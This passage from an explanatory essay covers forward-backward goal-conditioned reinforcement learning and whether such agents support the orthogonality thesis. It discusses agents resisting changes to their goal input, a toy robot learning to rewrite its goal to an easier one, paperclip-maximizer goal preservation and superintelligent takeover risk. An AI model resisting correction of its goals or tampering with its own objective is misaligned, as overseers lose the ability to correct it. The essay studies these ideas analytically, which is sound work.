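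The two landings from the previous section show what this adds. On landing J the robot can take only a or b, and on landing K it can take only c. Let B be (1, 0, 0) for room x, (0, 1, 0) for room y and (0, 0, 1) for the bottom of the stairs.

| Reward | Task vector w | Value of going to J | Value of going to K | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in x | (1, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | J |
| 1 in x and 1 in y | (1, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 1.0 | K |
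| 1 in x and 0.5 in y | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.7 | 0.75 | K |
| −1 at the bottom of the stairs | (0, 0, −1) | −0.3 | 0 | K |

For the second reward, FB gives J the correct value of 0.7 because all its counts come from one policy. Adding goal-conditioned values gave 1.4.

The first row is a state-reaching goal, and its task vector is just B(x). A goal-conditioned agent can be seen as an FB agent that accepts only the task vectors of single states, so it cannot take the objectives in the other three rows as input.

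### Results on new rewards

The derivation assumes that F and B match the visit counts exactly. Jeen tested what happens when F and B are learned from small or low-quality datasets. The agents trained on recorded movements of simulated robots and were then tested on tasks whose rewards they hadn't trained on.

FB overestimated the value of actions missing from the data. In a maze with a point-shaped robot, its predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and less varied, although the resulting policies all earned little reward. Conservative methods such as CQL address this problem for a single reward, but in FB it affects every task vector at once.

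Jeen illustrates the failure with a dataset that had all leftward actions removed. After a million training steps, FB could reach neither of two target locations. A conservative version, which lowers the values of unrecorded actions across all tasks, reached both using the remaining actions.

Two conservative versions of FB outperformed plain FB across the main benchmark. For any score threshold, the share of their results that cleared it was at least as large as plain FB's. Their advantage grew as the datasets shrank.

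Noisy observations can make an FB agent pursue the wrong objective even when the user supplies the right rewards. In tests on a simulated walking robot, noise in the input to B made the agent mistake its task, because the task vector comes from B's embeddings of the rewarded states. Noise in the input to F and the policy made it mistake the state it was in. Jeen's remedy was to give the networks a memory of recent observations and actions.

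General pretraining didn't help later learning much either. Jeen pretrained agents on 100,000 random transitions, then continued training them on a larger and better dataset. After 250,000 learning steps, they did no better than agents trained from scratch. Letting pretrained agents collect 250,000 new transitions of their own didn't reliably improve them.

### Why one representation doesn't serve every reward

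A task vector with too few numbers can't distinguish all rewards. Suppose B outputs only two numbers, and gives rooms x and y the same embedding, (1, 0), and the bottom of the stairs (0, 1). A reward of 1 in x and a reward of 1 in y then have the same task vector, so no reward will make the robot prefer one room to the other, though it can still learn to avoid the stairs. More generally, if there are more states than numbers in the vector, some differences between rewards are lost when the agent computes w, and which ones are lost depends on training.

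A longer vector doesn't help with places missing from the data. If the corridor robot has recorded only cells 1 to 8 and the reward is in cell 10, every labeled state has a reward of 0, so the task vector is (0, 0, …, 0) and the robot has no reason to choose one action over another. A user could label cell 10 separately, but both networks would have to extrapolate to it.

Even with good data, F has to predict visits for a different policy at each task vector, and it gets the most training on the vectors sampled most often. The sampling distribution acts as a prior over tasks, as the training goal distribution does for an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. Random vectors correspond to random patterns of reward, few of which resemble anything a person would ask for. An FB agent can therefore accept any reward function, but it may perform much better on some than on others.

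The choice of what to predict also favors certain objectives. FB counts discounted visits, so for a single goal it learns to spend as much time there as possible. It isn't designed to reach the goal at exactly step 20. A related result concerns unsupervised skill learning, in which an agent first practices behaviors that an observer could tell apart and later uses them to reach goals. The methods differ in what the observer sees, such as the final state or the whole trajectory. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that each common criterion for reaching a goal has its own matching version of this training, and conclude that no single version is best for all of them.

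An FB agent could follow "visit cell 3, then cell 8" only if a flag were added to its state before training. DeepLTL can follow the same instruction because its automaton supplies the needed memory at test time. But DeepLTL cannot be given a reward of 1 in x and 0.5 in y, because a formula treats all acceptable outcomes as equally good.

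## From goal-conditioned agents to the orthogonality thesis

A corridor robot that goes to whichever cell number it is given seems to demonstrate the orthogonality thesis, because its goal can change while its weights, and apparently its intelligence, stay the same. How strongly this supports the thesis depends on which version of the thesis is meant and on whether the input number is a final goal.

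### Versions of the thesis

Several authors have restated the thesis since Bostrom. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, separates a weak form from a strong one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) asks whether the thesis has to hold in every environment. Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes building an agent with any chosen goal from building one agent that can switch between goals while it runs.

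| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal | Many goals that no intelligent agent could possibly have |
| Armstrong, for AIs that people could build | High intelligence puts very little constraint on an AI's final goals | Construction methods that all lead to a narrow range of goals |
| Yudkowsky, strong form | Wanting an outcome adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to get it | A goal that a paid agent could pursue well but an agent that wanted it could not |
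| Miller and colleagues, strong form | Almost every pairing can exist in any environment | An environment in which intelligent agents give up many goals |
| *Orthogonality is expensive*, at runtime | One agent can switch between arbitrary goals | Goals that the agent can't switch to |

Goal-conditioned agents directly test only whether one agent can switch between goals. Bostrom's thesis is that for any goal there is some possible AI that pursues it, which doesn't require one AI that can pursue them all. A reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* on the Effective Altruism Forum made this point about the thesis's word order. Ten robots that can each reach only one dock would satisfy the thesis for those ten docks.

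Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He explicitly excludes Bostrom's exceptions from the thesis, which are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

The name has also caused confusion. Many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would be a claim about the AIs people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people slide from "a hostile superintelligence is possible" to "a hostile superintelligence is likely".

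### The argument in five premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the thesis with chess computers, which differ in skill but share one goal. A goal-conditioned agent is the reverse case, with one set of weights and many goals. No published text seems to use such agents as evidence for the thesis, so the argument has to be reconstructed. It needs five premises:

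1. One trained agent can pursue many goals with its weights unchanged.
2. Its competence depends little on which goal it has.
3. The goals it accepts are a fair sample of possible final goals.
4. The goal in its input is a final goal in Bostrom's sense.
5. The same pattern holds as intelligence rises.

If all five are true, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

### One agent and many goals

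The evidence for premise 1 is strong, from robot arms that take a target position to forward-backward agents that take a reward function.

The main worry is that a network can ignore its goal input, but a researcher can detect this by changing the goal. Millidge raises a different doubt. A planner has a separate world model, search procedure and reward function, and an engineer can swap any of them. Most trained policies aren't divided this way, and a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another. He thinks developers accept this because planning at every step takes far more computation. Training on many goals recovers some of the flexibility. Millidge's point doesn't refute Premise 1, which only requires that some agents can switch goals.

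Premise 2 is harder to defend. When the dynamics are the same for every goal, an agent can use what it learns about them for many goals, and the world-model theorem shows that broad competence requires such knowledge. But after training on the right side of a table, full GOAT was worse at pushing boxes to the left. It did far worse when a puck had to slide farther than in training.

Some goals are harder for any agent, and more varied training narrows the gap in competence, but these facts only partly defend the premise. The argument holds intelligence fixed while the goal changes. If the robot becomes clumsy when its goal moves to the left, the engineer has changed its effective skill along with its goal, so the robot no longer illustrates the same intelligence with a different goal. The premise is therefore reasonable only for goals across which competence stays roughly level.

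### Whether the goals are a fair sample

A target position for a box, given as three 32-bit numbers, can take about 8 × 10²⁸ values. These goals are all box positions, so a huge goal space can still contain only one kind of goal.

Richer goal inputs can specify a wider range of objectives. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a set of constraints on one or several consecutive states, which covers more than reaching a particular state. Logical formulas and reward functions can express still more. But engineers decide before training which goals can be expressed, and goals of reaching a state leave out most objectives about history, averages and risk.

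A commenter on a draft of *General Purpose Intelligence* raised a more basic problem. If a goal is any ranking of world-states, there are uncountably many goals, but any language can describe only countably many, a vanishing fraction of the total. This limit applies equally to every agent, including humans, so it is better treated as a reason to restrict the thesis to goals that some agent could represent, as Armstrong already does. Even then, premise 3 is unproven, because nobody has a way to draw a random sample of the remaining goals. A test on goals that someone picked for a robot covers only a narrow range of them.

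### Whether the input is a final goal

Armstrong informally counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A corridor robot given the input 7 meets this test because it ends up in cell 7 wherever it starts.

The same behavior would also fit a robot with one permanent final goal, "do whatever the input specifies", for which going to cell 7 is only a means, as an errand is for an employee. The training setup encourages this reading, because researchers can treat the state and the goal as one larger state with a single reward function. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* makes a related argument that a language model playing a character isn't well described as that character, and that the larger system remains a process for narrowing down possible outputs.

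The two descriptions make different predictions about how an agent treats its goal input. An agent whose final goal is cell 7 has a reason to stop anyone from changing its input to 2, while an agent that wants to satisfy whatever its input specifies has no such reason and might even write an easier goal there. The corridor robot can't affect its input, so its behavior fits both descriptions equally well.

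Whether a system has a goal may depend only on how well a description in terms of beliefs and desires predicts its behavior. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses methods based on it. The paper also mentions a proposed link between goal-directedness and adapting well to unfamiliar settings. By that standard, a robot that rarely reaches distant targets pursues them less convincingly than nearby ones.

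The defender can get around the problem in practice by fixing the input permanently at 7. "Do what the input specifies" and "go to cell 7" then describe the same policy. Armstrong uses a similar construction. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, with no loss of intelligence. If one program contains both the threatened agent and the one holding the gun, the whole program pursues the task as its goal. People's instrumental goals, such as filling in forms and walking dogs, are far more varied than their final ones, so this construction greatly widens the range of goals an AI could have.

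Holding the input fixed makes premise 4 plausible for behavior, which is probably all that matters for predicting what a robot does. It also changes the evidence, which now concerns many agents that share weights rather than one agent with many goals.

### Whether the pattern holds at higher intelligence

The same commenter suggested that defenders need an "Upscalability thesis", which holds that if an agent with a given goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with that goal. Experiments on goal-conditioned agents provide little evidence for this. Deeper networks helped an ant robot reach more distant goals in a maze, but even the 64-layer agent still only controlled an ant robot. The world-model theorem is more encouraging, since it suggests that wider competence requires more knowledge that isn't specific to any one goal.

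*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the orthogonality thesis on evolutionary grounds. It argues that evolved intelligence is inherently bound up with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Similarly, a robot that practices on the right side of a table learns little about the left. But hindsight relabeling lets a robot learn about goals it was never pursuing, which weakens the link between an agent's goals and its knowledge. The robot's goal is also a separate input that someone can edit, unlike an animal's needs.

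*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that pure reason can't force a goal on a mind. It argues that goals favoring intelligence, open options and better world models have a systematic advantage among agents that compete and improve themselves. If so, some pairings of intelligence and goal would be rare in practice, though still possible. Goal-conditioned agents can't test this, because the engineer assigns each goal and agents with useless goals face no competition.

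So premise 5 rests mainly on theory, and the full argument is only as strong as that.

### A route that needs only existence

The orthogonality thesis requires only that a suitable agent could exist for each goal, so a defender can argue from training and doesn't need a single agent that takes different goals as input. A general learning procedure accepts any reward function, so someone could train a separate agent for each goal that a reward can express. If the training works, an agent with that goal exists.

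In very small worlds this is close to a theorem. Under its standard assumptions, Q-learning converges to the best policy whatever the rewards are. In the corridor, a robot can learn to go to cell 10, to avoid cell 10 or to pace between cells 4 and 5, all with the same algorithm and table size.

This argument requires only a good policy for each goal, so one policy's failure on an unfamiliar goal doesn't refute it. If a robot's policy was trained on the right side of a table and can't reach targets on the left, an engineer can train another policy for the left.

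Armstrong extends the idea to high intelligence. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, and in that setting no other agent can outperform it by more than a constant. AIXI can't run on any real computer, so Armstrong imagines a similar super-agent designing an AI that could exist in our world and would serve the super-agent's goal. If the super-agent could succeed, such an AI is possible, even though the super-agent itself could not be built.

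Someone who denies the thesis for a goal G must therefore claim that no efficient agent with that goal could exist. Armstrong points out that this implies no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one, no evolutionary pressure could produce one, and a highly motivated human society would fail to design one even with a million years and huge resources. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

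He also argues from oracles, AIs that only answer questions accurately. Anyone who had a superintelligent oracle could attach it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each possible action leads to and pick the one that is best for G, so the combined system would be superintelligent and pursue G. The world-model theorem implies that an experimenter could do something similar on a small scale, by recovering the corridor's transition probabilities from one robot's choices and giving them to a planner with a different goal.

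Armstrong's defense is stronger against what he calls convergence than against what he calls incompleteness. Incompleteness is the view that some large categories of goals are out of reach for any superintelligence humans design. Convergence is the view that all such AIs would end up with one of a small set of goals, and it would have to happen even if designers foresaw it and tried to prevent it. Armstrong also questions why designers who missed their target would produce AIs with more similar goals rather than more varied ones. The known cases of goal misgeneralization fit more varied goals better, since the agents learned different wrong goals depending on what had been correlated with reward.

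Those cases also show a gap in the argument from training, since rewarding an agent for reaching the coin doesn't guarantee that it will learn to pursue the coin. But showing that such an agent can exist requires only one training setup that works, and slightly more varied CoinRun levels made a large difference.

### Goals that are hard to learn or compute

A procedure that accepts any reward function may still learn nothing from some of them. Suppose a robot faces 50 switches and earns a reward only when they match a secret pattern. Trying a million patterns per second, it would need about 18 years on average to find the right one. Until then every attempt earns the same reward, so nothing in its training favors one policy over another.

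Yet an engineer who knows the pattern can easily write a program that pursues this goal and reaches it in at most 50 flips. Similarly, hindsight relabeling helped an agent solve the 50-bit problem because the agent could read the target pattern in its input. The secret pattern is hard to learn from reward but easy to pursue once known, so it weakens the argument for the thesis that relies on training, but not the thesis itself.

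Other goals are hard to pursue even when everyone knows what they are. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe to equal 0 as often as possible. Nobody knows how to control the output of such a hash. We couldn't do it even if aliens offered to pay us, so an agent that failed would have no special defect. The strong form of his thesis compares the agent with someone paid to pursue the same goal. A human offered a fortune for each paperclip would have no trouble planning how to make them, and the thesis holds that an agent that simply wanted paperclips could plan at least as well.

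Armstrong is more permissive about impossible goals. He notes that an agent could sincerely try to disprove a basic rule of logic, and that some mathematicians have attempted something like it. But reward can't train an agent toward an outcome that never happens, so the goal would have to come from a description. A planner can use such a description, but a policy trained from scratch on that reward cannot.

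The training route is also limited by what rewards can express. AIXI, which Armstrong's argument relies on heavily, may be a poor example of an agent that cares about the world. Yudkowsky points out that a computable version of AIXI can care only about functions of its own sensory data, so it would be hard to make it want diamonds rather than a signal that reports diamonds. He doesn't think this damages the thesis, which needs just one suitable agent among all possible designs.

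### Two notions of intelligence

Most defenders of the orthogonality thesis care about it because it supports an argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the thesis itself, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon object that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first is about general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the senses differ.

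Müller and Cannon also try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals, as humans do, and someone raised to count grains of sand might come to see this as a waste of time. So it's no longer obvious that a general intelligence could have any goal. An instrumental intelligence could, but then it's harder to explain why it would be dangerous. A chess program considers only moves on the board, and becomes dangerous only if it can also notice facts outside the game, such as that it can't win when somebody has turned it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system able to notice that could never notice that some things matter more than winning. They think the line between the thoughts it can have and those it can't looks arbitrary.

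Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, it would conclude that the claim is false. He says that greater intelligence makes false claims harder to accept, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

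Bostrom had anticipated part of the dispute by separating intelligence from rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Yudkowsky makes the same point about danger, arguing that an agent able to build structures around stars to capture their energy is no less powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent.

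Goal-conditioned agents don't help settle this. Their objective is set from outside and stays fixed, which is the structure Müller and Cannon call instrumental. So they support the thesis at most in the sense its critics already accept.

### Whether a reflective agent would revise its goal

Häggström argues that an agent would rarely change its final goal, because its only standard for judging the change is the goal it has now. A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has.

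There are exceptions. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer then rewrites its own goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Miller and colleagues use such environment-dependent cases to argue against the strong form of the thesis, but they accept that the weak form, which needs only some suitable environment, survives. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store.

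Ordinary goal-conditioned agents never face such a choice, because no action changes the goal during an episode. Suppose the corridor robot gets a new action that changes its goal from a dock in cell 10 to one in cell 3. If it takes this action in cell 4, it then sees only the new goal, moves to cell 3 and ends the episode. Whether it learns to switch depends on which goal the engineer uses to compute the reward, the original or the new one.

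| Goal that determines the reward | Value of switching | Value of walking to cell 10 | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original one | 0 | 0.59 | Never switch |
| The current one | 0.90 | 0.59 | Switch immediately |

The robot trained on the original goal behaves like Häggström's paperclip maximizer, and the other takes the easier option. A better learner would reach either result sooner. Neither robot evaluates whether cell 3 is a better goal, and nothing in its training would reward it for doing so.

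Müller and Cannon's worry would come true only if an agent had a standard that doesn't come from its current goal. Häggström thinks the best candidate is an objective morality. Such a morality would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover it, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his own argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

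He also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. An agent's final goal can be pictured as a point that moves as the agent reflects. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could come to rest at nearly any point. If objective morality compels every intelligent agent, it can come to rest at only one. In the middle position, there are a moderate number of resting points, and designers would need to start an AI near a good one. A goal-conditioned robot cannot change the goal its user sets, so the stability of that goal is no evidence about where a reflective agent's goal would settle.
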